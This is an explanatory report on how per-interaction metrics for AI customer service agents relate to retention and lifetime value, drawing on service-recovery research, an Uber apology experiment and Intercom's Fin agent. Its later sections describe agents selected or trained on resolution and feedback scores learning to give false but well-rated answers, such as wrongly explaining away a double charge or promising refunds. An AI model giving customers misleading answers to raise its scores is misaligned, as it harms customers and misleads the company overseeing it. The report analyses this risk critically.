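# Per-interaction metrics and long-term customer relationships in AI customer service

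## AI service agents and the numbers used to judge them

An AI service agent is a language-model system that answers a company's customers directly and may act on their accounts, for example by refunding a payment or replacing a bank card. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fitting replies, and it becomes an agent when it is given access to the company's systems. Companies mostly judge these agents by per-interaction metrics, which score a single conversation and ignore what the customer does afterwards. Companies also care about relationship value, which is what a continuing relationship is worth to the company in future profit and to the customer in solved problems and sustained trust. A conversation can score well and still damage the relationship, so agents chosen or trained for high scores may pick up habits that drive customers away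 and weaken their trust.

### A double charge, from complaint to closed case

Suppose a customer writes in to complain that a shop charged them twice for one £60 order. The agent reads the message, then looks up the shop's policy on duplicate payments and the customer's recent transactions. If it finds two identical charges, it can send a refund through the payment system, tell the customer when to expect the money and close the case. If the account is harder to interpret (one charge might be a temporary hold by the customer's bank), it can ask a question, offer an explanation or pass the conversation to a human (a "handover").

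*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI service agent works at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Nubank's engineers turn the written procedures for human staff into "routines", ordered steps that the model receives along with its other instructions. The model also gets reply templates, descriptions of the tools it may call, and a scratchpad of what it has found so far. It then alternates between reasoning about the case and calling tools until it finishes, fails or needs something from the customer. It hands the case to human staff when the case falls outside its routines, when it can't retrieve the data, or when it has low confidence in its answer.

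Two of Nubank's design rules would matter a good deal for refunds. The agent may confirm an outcome only after the tool has returned a success response. Every tool that changes something must also be safe to call twice, because a model that gets an unclear response may try again. Without that safeguard, a customer who was charged twice could get two refunds.

Some agents can't act at all. The earliest version of Nubank's card-delivery agent could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a human. An agent like that can explain the refund policy to the customer with the double charge, but it can't return the £60.

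Tools that assist human staff differ from AI service agents, even when both use the same model. An assistant drafts a reply or finds the right policy, and an employee decides what to send. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between "customer-facing" and "agent-facing" uses, where "agent" has its older call-centre meaning of a human employee. The distinction matters because an employee who thinks a suggested reply is wrong can discard it before the customer reads it.

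Estimates of how many companies use AI service agents vary widely. Salesforce, which sells them, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and reported that 66% of customer service organisations used agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. That figure includes agents doing internal work such as routing cases. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people across all industries, asked more strictly whether their organisations were scaling agents up. For service operations, 9% said yes, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary. The lower figure is probably the better guide to companies in general, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in any business function around the turn of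 the year. Customers have been slower still to take up the technology. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 of them and found no statistically significant change in their use of company chatbots since 2022.

### What each metric counts

**Resolution rate** is the share of conversations counted as solved by the agent. Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference*, a glossary for companies building agents with its software, counts two quite different events as resolutions. In a confirmed resolution, the customer answers yes when asked whether the problem is solved. In an assumed resolution, the customer doesn't respond, and the agent's logic determines that it succeeded. Other vendors use different criteria. The rate also depends on the denominator. Microsoft divides by "engaged" sessions, which leaves out people who gave up after the greeting.

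**Containment** is the share of conversations that end without reaching a human, whether or not anyone solved the problem. *Chatbot containment rate*, from the vendor Decagon, gives the formula as contained sessions divided by all sessions entering the automated channel. It describes contained sessions as "fully resolved", but its definition also includes any session that ends without a transfer request, so a customer who gives up in frustration raises containment. Ada, another vendor, objects that containment shows only that the customer stayed inside the automated conversation.

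**Handle time** is the time spent on one contact, including the work after it. For incoming calls, Genesys' *average handle time (AHT)* gives the average as

$$\text{AHT} = \frac{\text{talk time} + \text{hold time} + \text{after-call work}}{\text{interactions handled}}$$

Microsoft's "average handle time" for AI agents is actually a median, measured from the start of the session to its resolution. It therefore seems to exclude conversations that are never resolved. Handle time can be short because the agent solved the problem quickly or because it brushed the customer off, so this metric can improve while measures of whether the fix lasted get worse.

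**First-contact resolution** is the share of cases solved at the first attempt. Microsoft's glossary requires that the customer not need to come back within seven days. *Measuring What Matters*, a post on Microsoft's product blog, also rules out any transfer, so a prompt handover to a human who fixes the problem could count as resolved under the glossary's definition but not under the post's. **Repeat contact** is the reverse, a customer returning with the same problem. Google Cloud's *Standard Reports* include a count of customers who came back within a timeframe that the company sets, but a raw count needs a further check that the problem is the same. Both metrics cover a short period after the conversation ends, so they are the least purely per-interaction of the set.

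The remaining metrics come from surveys. A **satisfaction score**, or CSAT, is the customer's rating of one conversation. Microsoft averages ratings on a scale from 1 to 5; other companies report the share of customers who gave a 4 or 5. **Net Promoter Score** (NPS) is based on asking customers how likely they are to recommend the company, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 0 to 6, so if 50% answer 9 or 10 and 20% answer 0 to 6, the score is 30. Service departments often use a "transactional" version, in which they ask the question right after a support conversation. A **customer effort score** averages customers' ratings of how easy it was to get their problem dealt with. It can differ from the satisfaction score, for example when a customer likes a courteous agent but has had to send the same receipt three times.

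Survey scores also conflict with containment. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise its transactional NPS by sending hard cases and frustrated customers straight to humans, but this lowers its self-service rate (the share of support needs met without a human). Nubank scores its AI agents and human experts separately, so the transfer presumably also keeps an unhappy customer's rating out of the AI agent's score.

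Three possible endings to the double charge illustrate how far the metrics can diverge. In the first, the agent refunds the £60 and the customer confirms that the problem is solved. In the second, the agent wrongly says that the extra charge is a temporary hold that will disappear in five days; the customer leaves without replying and comes back on day nine. In the third, the agent hands the case to a human, who makes the refund. The times and ratings are invented, but the scoring follows the definitions above.

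| | Agent refunds | Agent wrongly explains the charge away | Human refunds after handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by the agent | Yes, confirmed | Yes, assumed | No |
| Contained | Yes | Yes | No |
| Handle time | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First-contact resolution, seven-day window | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless transfers rule it out |
| Satisfaction score | 5 | No answer | 5 |
| Repeat contact, 14-day window | No | Yes | No |

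The wrong explanation scores better than the handover on resolution, containment and handle time. It doesn't lower the average satisfaction score, because the customer never filled in the survey. The error shows up only in the repeat-contact count, and only because the window for counting repeat contacts is longer than nine days.

### Why call centres count this way

Per-interaction metrics are older than language models. *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI* (Veiga, 2026) quotes the industry analyst Zeus Kerravala as saying that call centres have historically measured success by metrics such as handle time and first-call resolution, and that these now matter less.

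Per-interaction metrics are appealing partly because they cost little to collect. The phone system already logs the length of every call, so handle time costs almost nothing, and a one-question survey costs little more. The numbers are also available quickly. Genesys assigns a call's handle time to the half-hour in which the employee finishes the paperwork, so a supervisor can act on it the same day. And each call is recorded under one employee's name, so a manager can compare two people doing the same job.

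Call centres also used handle time to plan staffing. A centre that takes 10,000 six-minute calls a day needs 1,000 hours of staff time, and cutting the average call by thirty seconds saves 83 hours. Most of that saving disappears when software handles the calls, but Microsoft's glossary still lists handle time as a metric for conversational agents, alongside first-contact resolution and CSAT.

### Retention and churn

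Retention is the share of customers who stay in a given period, and churn is the share who leave. If a company starts the month with 1,000 customers and 30 of them leave by the end, churn is 3% and retention is 97%. Customers who join during the month aren't counted. Leaving is a definite event for a phone contract or a subscription, but a shop has to choose a rule for when a customer has left, such as no purchase for a year, so it may not know about the loss until long afterwards. Companies use retention to estimate customer lifetime value, the discounted sum of the profit they expect from a customer.

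These measures are much closer to what a company ultimately wants, but they are much harder to use. The customer with the double charge may cancel four months later, after a price rise and a friend's recommendation of a rival, and nobody can say how much the £60 contributed. Microsoft concedes in its blog post that the most important business metrics are "trailing and hard to attribute" to a conversation or an agent.

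There is a statistical problem as well. For an experiment that assigns customers at random to two versions of an agent, a common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome and $\delta$ the difference to detect. (This gives about an 80% chance of spotting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) Suppose the worse version raises monthly churn from 3% to 3.3%. Detecting that takes more than 50,000 customers in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in a satisfaction score with a standard deviation of 1.2 takes about 2,300 ratings. And if only one customer in ten ever meets the behaviour that does the damage, the average difference in churn shrinks tenfold and the number needed grows a hundredfold, unless the company can pick out the same kind of case in both groups. A very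 large bank could run that experiment. Most companies couldn't.

Microsoft's glossary includes a "retention delta", the difference in retention between customers whose interactions involved the agent and matched customers whose interactions did not. It is listed among the outcomes that the agent influences but does not directly produce. Matching is a weaker way to isolate the agent's effect than random assignment. People who contact support tend to have a problem, so if many people in the comparison group never had one, the difference will partly measure the effect of having a problem.

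### The question in testable form

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Containment might track good service fairly well while nobody is trying to raise it, but much less well after a company has selected, instructed or trained an agent to raise it.

Microsoft warns that individual measures of AI agents "over-optimize narrow behaviors", and proposes a composite score covering how well the agent understands, reasons and responds. This score may well be harder to game than handle time alone, but the components Microsoft lists still come from the conversation itself, so it would be another per-interaction metric.

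Whether any of this actually costs companies customers is an empirical matter, and the claim has three links that people can test separately:

1. **The metric changes the agent's behaviour.** The direct test is to build versions of an agent that differ only in the score used to select or train them, give them the same cases and compare what they do.
2. **The behaviour harms customers.** Here the evidence has to come from outside the score: whether the refund arrived, how many times the customer had to ask, how much money or time the customer lost.
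3. **Harmed customers leave, or trust the company less.** This takes months of following customers up, preferably after random assignment, because unhappy customers differ from contented ones in plenty of other ways.

People in the industry often assume that customers who are harmed will leave. Gupta and colleagues write that a single poor interaction "can erode trust and drive churn", but they offer this as a reason for high standards and do not measure it. The assumption could easily be wrong in some markets. A customer with a mortgage, or with only one broadband provider in the street, may put up with bad service for years, and the company's retention figures would not reflect the harm to that customer.

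## What a service contact does to retention and lifetime value

Whether a company loses money by skimping on service depends on the third link, which is how many of the harmed customers leave. With ordinary figures for an annual subscription, a company that saves $5 on each contact loses the whole saving if just 1.5% of customers leave because of it.

### What one point of retention is worth

Suppose a customer pays once a year and the next payment is due now. The company keeps a margin of *m* from each payment after the costs of supplying the customer. The customer stays from one year to the next with probability *r*, the retention rate. The company discounts future profit at a yearly rate *d* because it would rather have a dollar now than next year.

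The payment that is about to arrive is worth *m*. The next one arrives only if the customer stays, and it arrives a year later, so its value today is *m* multiplied by *r*/(1+*d*). Every later payment picks up another factor of *r*/(1+*d*). Adding them all up gives the customer lifetime value:

$$V = m + m\left(\frac{r}{1+d}\right) + m\left(\frac{r}{1+d}\right)^2 + \cdots = \frac{m(1+d)}{1+d-r}$$

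With a margin of $100, retention of 80% and a discount rate of 10%, *V* is 110 divided by 0.30, or about $367.

Suppose this customer contacts the company about a problem. If the payment already on its way is safe, the contact can change only whether the customer renews a year from now. A customer who renews will again be about to pay, and so will again be worth $367, or $333 in today's money. Each percentage point of next year's retention is therefore worth about $3.33. If handling the contact more cheaply saves $5 but makes the customer 1.5 percentage points more likely to leave, the company gains nothing.

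The $5 appears in the month's accounts, but detecting a rise in yearly churn from 20% to 21.5% would take a year-long experiment with about 11,700 customers in each group.

The break-even figure of 1.5 points applies if the contact affects only one renewal. If it permanently lowers the customer's annual retention from 80% to 79%, lifetime value falls from $367 to $355. Each point then costs the company almost $12, and a rise in churn of about 0.4 points cancels the $5. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how long a bad contact affects customers' decisions to renew.

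Margins matter just as much. At a margin of $10 a year instead of $100, a point of retention is worth 33 cents, and churn would have to rise by more than 15 points to outweigh the $5 saving. A shop with margins that low has little financial reason to pay for $15 conversations with a human, which would have to keep 45 more customers in every hundred to cover their cost.

A locked-in customer, who would have to pay a large fee to leave, might have a retention rate of 98%. At the original margin of $100, that customer is worth $917 and each point of retention is worth $8.33. A point is worth less for a customer who is free to leave, but that customer is also more likely to leave after a bad contact. Suppose a bad contact makes the free customer 3 points likelier to leave and the locked-in customer only 0.3 points likelier. The company loses $10 on the free customer and $2.50 on the locked-in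 one. Because it saves $5 on the contact, it still comes out $2.50 ahead on the locked-in customer. Both customers lose the same time and money, but the company has a financial reason to skimp only on the locked-in one, and it can create more such customers by deliberately making it difficult to leave.

A company that puts its average retention rate into the formula will tend to undervalue its customers when some are much more loyal than others. If half the customers stay with probability 95% and half with probability 65%, the average is still 80%, but the average lifetime value is $489 rather than $367, because the loyal half pay for so long. The formula also omits the effect of what angry customers tell other people.

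Shops make a similar calculation when they decide how much stock to hold. *Measuring and Mitigating the Costs of Stockouts* describes a model by Hall and Porteus (2000) in which two firms compete. In the model, counting the future business they lose when they run out leads the firms to hold more stock and run out less often. A company that counted lost renewals would presumably spend more on some of its service contacts for the same reason.

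### How customers judge a repair

Many contacts begin with a mistake by the company. Marketing researchers call its efforts to fix the mistake and keep the customer "service recovery". In *Service Recovery Paradox*, de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007) explain customers' reactions by comparing the company's response with what they expected when they complained. Customers may end up pleased if the company does better than they expected, but if it does worse, it has failed them twice, first in the original service and then in the repair.

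Customers judge a service recovery by more than the size of the refund. Smith, Bolton and Wagner (1999) set out three kinds of justice in a recovery, and *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to score AI agents. Distributive justice concerns whether the outcome is appropriate to the failure and its effect on the customer. Procedural justice concerns the process of reaching that outcome. Interactional justice concerns how the company treated the customer along the way.

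For the customer with the £60 double charge, a fair outcome is £60 back, plus any overdraft fee the extra charge caused. A fair procedure means the customer explains the problem once and gets the money within a few days. Fair treatment means whoever answers believes the customer, or at least checks before disagreeing, and explains honestly what happened. A company can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. It might refund the full £60 with a gracious apology after making the customer send the same bank statement three times. That case would count as a success in the resolution rate, and a single satisfaction rating wouldn't show which part the customer was rating.

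MIT Sloan Management Review's *Recovering and Learning from Service Failure* reports that most customers in its own research were dissatisfied with how companies resolved their complaints. It also cites other studies in which most customers felt worse about the company after going through its recovery process than before.

### The service recovery paradox

Hart, Heskett and Sasser wrote in 1990 that "a good recovery can turn angry, frustrated customers into loyal ones". They also suggested that it can create more goodwill than if nothing had gone wrong, which researchers call the service recovery paradox. If the paradox held generally, a company could worry less about mistakes, including those made by an AI service agent, as long as it fixed them well.

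De Matos and colleagues tested the claim by pooling earlier studies. Some of these compared customers who had a failure and a strong recovery with customers who had no failure; others compared the same people before and after. After setting aside one sample of more than 48,000 people, which would have swamped all the rest, de Matos and colleagues had 23 samples to work with. They found the paradox in what customers felt but not in what customers planned to do:

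| Outcome after a strong recovery, compared with no failure | Samples | People | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | 0.125 | 0.032 to 0.217 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −0.072 | −0.143 to about 0 |
| Recommending the company to others | 6 | 672 | −0.080 | −0.227 to 0.066 |

A positive correlation here means that recovered customers scored higher than customers who had no problem. The satisfaction effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 0.3 points on a five-point rating scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. The effect on intentions is smaller, has the opposite sign, and is statistically borderline. The paper reports a p-value of 0.068 and gives the top of the interval as −0.002 in one place and 0.002 in another. Either way, the average effect on intentions is unlikely to be more than slightly positive.

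Recovery can still be worth doing. The comparison is with customers who never had a problem, and once a customer has complained, the company can only decide how well to fix the problem.

The effects also varied widely. The satisfaction effect was 0.495 in hotels, 0.044 in restaurants and slightly negative in all other services combined. De Matos and colleagues suggest that hotel guests in the middle of a trip can't easily go elsewhere, so they have more reason to seek a remedy and more chance of getting one. However, only four samples came from hotels. The paradox was stronger among students than among other people (0.184 against 0.060, a borderline difference) and weaker in studies with more reliable questionnaires. Most of the studies were also too small. On average, they had about a 30% chance of detecting the pooled satisfaction effect and a 22% chance of detecting the pooled effect on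 intentions, which helps explain why researchers had contradicted one another for years.

Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007), in *The service recovery paradox*, found that the paradox does appear in some circumstances. According to de Matos and colleagues' account of the results, it is more likely when the failure is minor, when it is the company's first with that customer, when the cause looks temporary and when the company had little control over it. The participants were business students, and the experiment covered a single service setting. Still, the conditions make sense, and charging a customer twice for one order would meet few of them. The shop controls its own payment system, and the customer may well wonder whether it will happen again.

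Repeated failures seem to matter most. De Matos and colleagues cite Maxham and Netemeyer (2002) as suggesting that a satisfying recovery may bring only a short-term gain. Customers are more likely to blame the company after a second failure, because two failures suggest a pattern. An agent that repairs each problem well could therefore get good ratings in every conversation from a customer who is slowly deciding to leave.

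### What customers feel and what they intend

De Matos and colleagues had a puzzling result to explain, since satisfied customers would be expected to come back. One possible explanation is that satisfaction only weakly predicts even the intention to buy again. An earlier meta-analysis by Szymanski and Henard, which they cite, found that it explained less than 25% of the variation in that intention. Customers may also consider different things when answering the two questions. They may rate the recovery on the refund and kind words they just received, but base their next purchase on whether they expect the company to get it right next time.

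Another defect of satisfaction scales is that their steps aren't equal. Xerox found that its "totally satisfied" customers were six times as likely to buy again over the following eighteen months as its "merely satisfied" ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding Customer Delight and Outrage*. This doesn't prove that moving someone up the scale would change what they buy, because customers who love a product will rate it highly and buy it again anyway. But two agents with the same average score could still have quite different numbers of returning customers, depending on how their ratings are spread.

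*Stop Trying to Delight Your Customers* (Dixon, Freeman and Toman, 2010), a well-known study published in the *Harvard Business Review*, proposes customer effort as a better predictor of loyalty than satisfaction. It surveyed more than 75,000 customers over three years about recent dealings with human staff and self-service systems. According to the trade site TrainingZone, the study found little correlation between satisfaction scores and loyalty. It also found that making a problem easy to solve increased loyalty more than exceeding expectations with a refund or a free product, which made customers only marginally more loyal.

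Henley Business School's *Are we working our customers too hard?* reports that 94% of customers who reported low effort said they intended to buy again, and 88% said they would spend more. Of those who had a hard time getting their problem solved, 81% said they intended to speak badly of the company. These percentages measure different things, so they should not be subtracted from one another. All three describe what customers told Dixon and his co-authors they intended to do, not what they did.

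Later accounts often omit that distinction and sometimes misreport the numbers. Microsoft, in its post on measuring AI agents, puts the intention to buy again at 96% after a low-effort experience and 9% after a high-effort one, and describes this as "directly translating into higher retention". The confusion seems to come from later work by Dixon's team. According to a newsletter, *The Effortless Experience*, that work found that 96% of high-effort customers became disloyal, against 9% of low-effort customers. If everyone who wasn't disloyal counted as loyal, 91% of the low-effort customers and 4% of the high-effort ones would be loyal. Microsoft seems to have kept the two numbers and swapped the groups. The error matters because companies that build AI service agents use figures like these to set their goals.

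Even the correct figures don't settle whether effort itself drives customers away. People with difficult problems put in more effort and are also less likely to get a solution. If they leave because their problem wasn't solved, a shorter, smoother conversation will not keep them. Henley Business School interviewed companies that use effort scores, and the consumer-facing ones agreed, based on their own analyses, that effort indicates loyalty better than satisfaction or Net Promoter Score does. However, the companies stayed anonymous, and their analyses are hard to judge because nobody outside has seen them.

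### Complaints and later purchases

Studies that use purchase records don't have to rely on customers' stated intentions. In *Customer complaints and recovery effectiveness*, Knox and van Oest (2014) followed 20,000 new customers of an internet and catalogue retailer for two and a half years, using records of what each one bought, when they complained and whether the company made amends. They write that no earlier study had measured how actual complaints and recoveries affect later purchasing. The customers had no contracts to cancel, so Knox and van Oest built a statistical model to estimate from purchase patterns when a customer had probably left for good.

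Customers who complained were substantially more likely to stop buying. Recovery reduced the damage but almost never eliminated it. So the paradox also fails for actual buying, which is a harder test than stated intentions. BI Norwegian Business School's *Complaint Management*, a summary of the same research for managers, concludes that companies should invest in preventing failures, since they can't expect recovery to make up for all the losses a failure causes.

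Theَ customer's history substantially changed the size of the effect. Earlier purchases reduced the harm from a complaint, and that protection lasted. Earlier complaints increased the harm, but only for a short time. Knox and van Oest found that the relationship quickly returned to normal if the customer stayed after the complaint and no second failure soon followed. That favours the version of the break-even calculation in which a bad contact puts one renewal at risk rather than all of them. It also means that a second complaint within a few weeks is far more dangerous than a first, though the two score the same on most per-interaction metrics.

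New customers are the likeliest to leave after a complaint, but research from BI Norwegian Business School does not support spending most of the recovery budget on them, because they take less future profit with them when they leave. In an invented example, a complaint that makes a new customer worth $150 ten percentage points likelier to leave costs the company $15, while one that makes an established customer worth $600 only five points likelier to leave costs $30. In the research, the greatest losses came from refusing to help established customers who had complained before. It describes these customers as quite forgiving of failures if somebody deals with the complaint, though a company might take them for habitual complainers and want to turn them away.

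These are observational data from one retailer. Knox and van Oest couldn't assign complaints at random, and customers who complain probably differ from those who have the same problem and say nothing. The retailer may also have helped some customers more readily than others. The study didn't involve AI service agents, but a company that uses them can still learn roughly how customers respond to an unresolved problem, because that response is likely to depend more on the problem than on who failed to resolve it.

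*The Long-Term Impact of Service Failure and Recovery*, by Norvell, Kumar and Dass, suggests similar caution about short-term scores. It tracked customers of casual restaurants. Those who had no problem were more satisfied than those who had a problem and a successful recovery. The recovered customers were in turn more satisfied than those who had a problem but didn't complain or got no satisfactory answer. But how often these groups came back over the medium and long run followed a substantially different pattern from their satisfaction scores.

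The value of a recovery also depends on the market. Morgeson and colleagues (2020), in *Turning Complaining Customers into Loyal Customers*, examined 35,597 complaining customers in 41 industries over ten years and questioned whether spending heavily on complaints is always justified. The link between handling a complaint well and keeping the customer varied with the industry, the product and the type of customer. The American Marketing Association's summary of the study, *Learning to Love Your Complaining Customers* (2020), advises managers to find out how strong the link is in their own industry before deciding how much to spend. This variation fits the arithmetic for low-margin and locked-in customers, and is a reason not to assume that Knox and van Oest's retail findings apply to a bank.

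### The Uber apology experiment

In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned recoveries in an experiment covering 1.5 million Uber riders in six of the company's largest American markets in 2017. Three of the four authors had worked for Uber, one of them as its chief economist.

They began from a theory of why apologies work at all. A rider whose trip runs late can't tell whether the company is careless or the traffic was bad. An apology helps only if it makes the rider more confident that the company is a good one. In their model, a company gains by apologising when

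$$\pi\,[F(b_1) - F(b_0)] > \kappa$$

Here *π* is the profit from a customer who stays and *κ* is the cost of the apology. The rider's confidence in the company is *b*₁ after an apology and *b*₀ without one, and *F* gives the probability of staying at each level of confidence. Like the earlier break-even calculation, this multiplies the value of a retained customer by the change in retention and compares the result with the cost of the contact.

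The model also implies that free apologies shouldn't work. If an apology costs nothing, careless companies will apologise as readily as good companies, so the rider learns nothing from getting one. An AI service agent's apologies fall into this category, because it can apologise in every conversation at almost no cost.

Riders entered the experiment after a trip that arrived much later than the app had first estimated. Uber set the threshold in each city to catch roughly the latest 5% of trips, usually those 10 to 15 minutes late. An hour after the ride, Uber emailed everyone except the control group, which got nothing. The eight groups combined four apology options (none, a basic apology, one that admitted fault, or one that promised to do better) with either a $5 coupon or no coupon. Halperin and colleagues tracked each rider's spending for 84 days.

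The wording made no detectable difference to average spending in the first week, so they pooled the three messages:

| After a late ride, Uber sent | Average spending in the next 7 days, net of discounts | Took another trip within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45.42 | 67.4% |
| A $5 coupon | $45.74 | 68.0% |
| An apology | $45.75 | 67.2% |
| An apology and a $5 coupon | $45.65 | 67.9% |

The differences are tiny and the groups weren't perfectly matched, so estimates that adjust for each rider's history are more reliable. After that adjustment, the coupon raised net spending by about 1.5% in the first week, with or without the basic apology. An apology without money had no clear effect in the first week, but by day 84, riders who had received only an apology were spending about 1% less than riders who had received no message. For most individual wordings, the drop was too small to separate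 from chance, but Halperin and colleagues found it significant when they pooled the messages.

Apologies that included a promise did particularly badly. When the email said Uber was working hard to provide reliable arrival times, the benefit of an accompanying coupon disappeared within three months. Halperin and colleagues also gave some riders a second or third apology after further late trips. The second made no significant difference. A third apology with a coupon reduced spending, compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Their explanation is that an apology raises expectations, so a company that is late again has also broken its word.

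Moderately late rides were the hardest to make up for. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a slight delay could happen to anyone and riders can blame an extreme one on the weather, but a moderate one looks like poor service. Research on the recovery paradox has a similar finding about control.

In an earlier comparison of late riders with otherwise similar riders who arrived on time, the team estimated that a very late trip cut later spending by 5 to 10%. If the two estimates are comparable, the coupon's 1.5% gain recovered roughly 15 to 30% of that loss. This agrees with Knox and van Oest, who found that recovery helps but doesn't fully make up for the failure. The coupon may well have a larger effect on riders who notice it, since riders opened only about 30% of the emails.

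Halperin and colleagues say the coupon yielded a positive return, but they measure spending net of discounts, not profit. In the first week, by their averages, the coupon alone raised gross spending by about 62 cents per rider and discounts by 30 cents. A company would need to keep nearly half of each extra dollar of fares to break even on that week. A lasting effect could still make the coupon profitable, since the estimates stayed slightly positive for three months, though later redemptions would add to the cost.

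Timing seems to matter as much as the money. Halperin and colleagues compared their coupon with a $5 promotion that Uber sent at random times, and estimated that the promotion lowered net spending by 8.3%. The comparison is rough, because riders could use the promotion several times but only within a week. Timing also seemed to matter in a separate experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2018) at Via, a shared-ride company, where $5 after a bad ride increased net spending, but neither $5 at random nor an apology without money had a significant effect. At Via, however, the effects came from late pickups rather than late arrivals, perhaps because people who share a car with strangers don't expect to arrive on time.

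Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) later published the study in *The Economic Journal* with the same main conclusions.

An earlier experiment by Abeler and colleagues (2010) seems to contradict them. They studied complaints on an auction website and found that a plain apology worked better than money. But they measured whether the customer changed the seller's rating, not whether the customer bought anything again. Halperin and colleagues point out that changing a rating requires very little of the customer. They add that the seller had offered the money in return for a better rating, which may have looked like a bribe, and they call both explanations speculative. If the first explanation is right, the cheapest way to improve a customer's rating may not increase what the customer later spends.

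## How a metric becomes an agent's behaviour

An AI service agent can come to close conversations in ways that hurt the customer without anyone telling it to. The company may keep whichever version scores best in tests, or a vendor may train the model on the outcomes of past conversations. The agent may copy actions that its own records mark as successful. A vendor paid per resolution also has a reason to build an agent that produces more of them. Of these, only training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Testing selects among versions that engineers have already made, the agent's records change what the model reads before it answers, and the fee influences the people who do the testing and training.

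The best-documented example is Fin, an AI service agent from the software company Intercom, which has since renamed itself after the agent. *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company in September. The company says Fin resolves an average of 76% of queries without a human.

### Keeping the version that wins

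In an A/B test, a company gives some customers the current agent and others a version with one change, such as a different model or an extra line of instructions. It keeps the version that scores higher, then tests another change. This involves no training, but after a few hundred rounds the agent consists largely of changes that raised the score.

Intercom executive Des Traynor told Fortune (2024) that the company had looked at millions of answers and chosen Anthropic's Claude as its main language model because Claude had the highest percentage of resolutions. Pedro Tabacof, a machine learning scientist at the company, told the podcast The Experimentation Edge that Intercom runs one or two dozen tests at a time and has adopted hundreds of changes, with resolution rate as one of the primary metrics. The company may test a change as small as a comma.

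In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Intercom's AI chief, Fergal Reid, said that his team cares about a tenth of a percentage point in the resolution rate. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, an A/B test needs about 3.4 million conversations in each group to detect a rise from 70% to 70.1%. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, was resolving almost two million conversations a week by March 2026, so the company could run such a test in about four weeks.

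Much of what this process selects is probably good for customers. Reid said on another podcast, Chain of Thought, that Fin's resolution rate had risen from about 30% at launch to nearly 70%, and that most of the gain came from the systems around the main model, such as those that search the client's help articles and rank the results. An agent that finds the right article more often will score better and help more people.

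Tabacof also described a test in which engineers gave Fin more of the conversation history to read before it answered. Positive feedback rose sharply, but so did hallucinations (made-up false statements), including false promises to process a refund. A company that looked only at feedback would have adopted the change. Intercom also had language models check the answers for hallucinations, so it rejected the change and rewrote the instructions to prevent the new errors. The second version hallucinated no more than the original and kept roughly half of the gain in feedback. Some of the lost gain presumably came from customers who had been pleased by false answers.

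This is direct evidence that a change can improve a customer-feedback metric partly by misleading people, and that a second metric can catch the problem if someone thinks to measure the right thing. Intercom has a similar safeguard for the resolution rate. According to Reid, a new version must raise assumed resolutions without lowering confirmed ones, because the company wants to avoid building "a deflection machine".

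An A/B test can hide damage to the customer relationship if it randomly assigns each conversation, rather than each customer, to a version. Suppose version A dismisses a customer's problem, and the customer comes back a week later and gets version B. The customer is now angrier and harder to satisfy, so B gets a low score, and the harm A did makes A look better by comparison.

### Training on conversation outcomes

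Post-training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes how to do it with a reward. The developer first builds a grader, which gives each answer a number. The training system then takes a prompt, such as a customer's question, samples several answers from the model and grades them. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely, and repeats the process across the whole dataset. In a simple version, the adjustment is

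$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *r*ᵢ is the grade of answer *a*ᵢ, *r̄* is the average grade of the *k* answers, and *π* is the probability that the model gives that answer in situation *s*. If four answers get grades of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so the update makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. Suppose the answer graded 0.9 was a polite message telling the customer that the double charge is a temporary hold and will disappear. The model will then give that message more often, even if it is false, because truth affects the update only through the grade.

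Reid told Chain of Thought, about a month before Intercom announced its own main model, that the company had built a "resolution model" because customers can't grade answers they never receive. The resolution model predicted whether an answer would resolve the customer's query, based on the signals customers give in real conversations. The reward combined this prediction with scores for length and formatting and the judgements of other language models. At the time, Intercom trained a model first and then A/B tested it, rather than using reinforcement learning on live conversations.

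The reward therefore included an estimate of a signal that only imperfectly shows whether the customer's problem was solved. Tabacof concedes that real resolution can't be measured exactly, because many customers leave without giving feedback. The trained model may learn to give answers that the resolution model scores too highly. A live test should reveal this, because real customers won't respond as predicted. But if customers believe a wrong explanation and say thank you, neither the training nor the live test will detect the error.

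Intercom announced its own model, Fin Apex 1.0, in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, the company trained it with reinforcement learning "grounded in real resolution outcomes", starting from an existing model whose weights were public. In Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, chief executive Eoghan McCabe wrote that nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations now ran on it. One large gaming client had seen its resolution rate go from 68% to 75% overnight. Apex 2.0 followed, along with a separate model for multi-step procedures such as changing a subscription. VentureBeat and the product page from Fin give these results:

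| Comparison | Resolutions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
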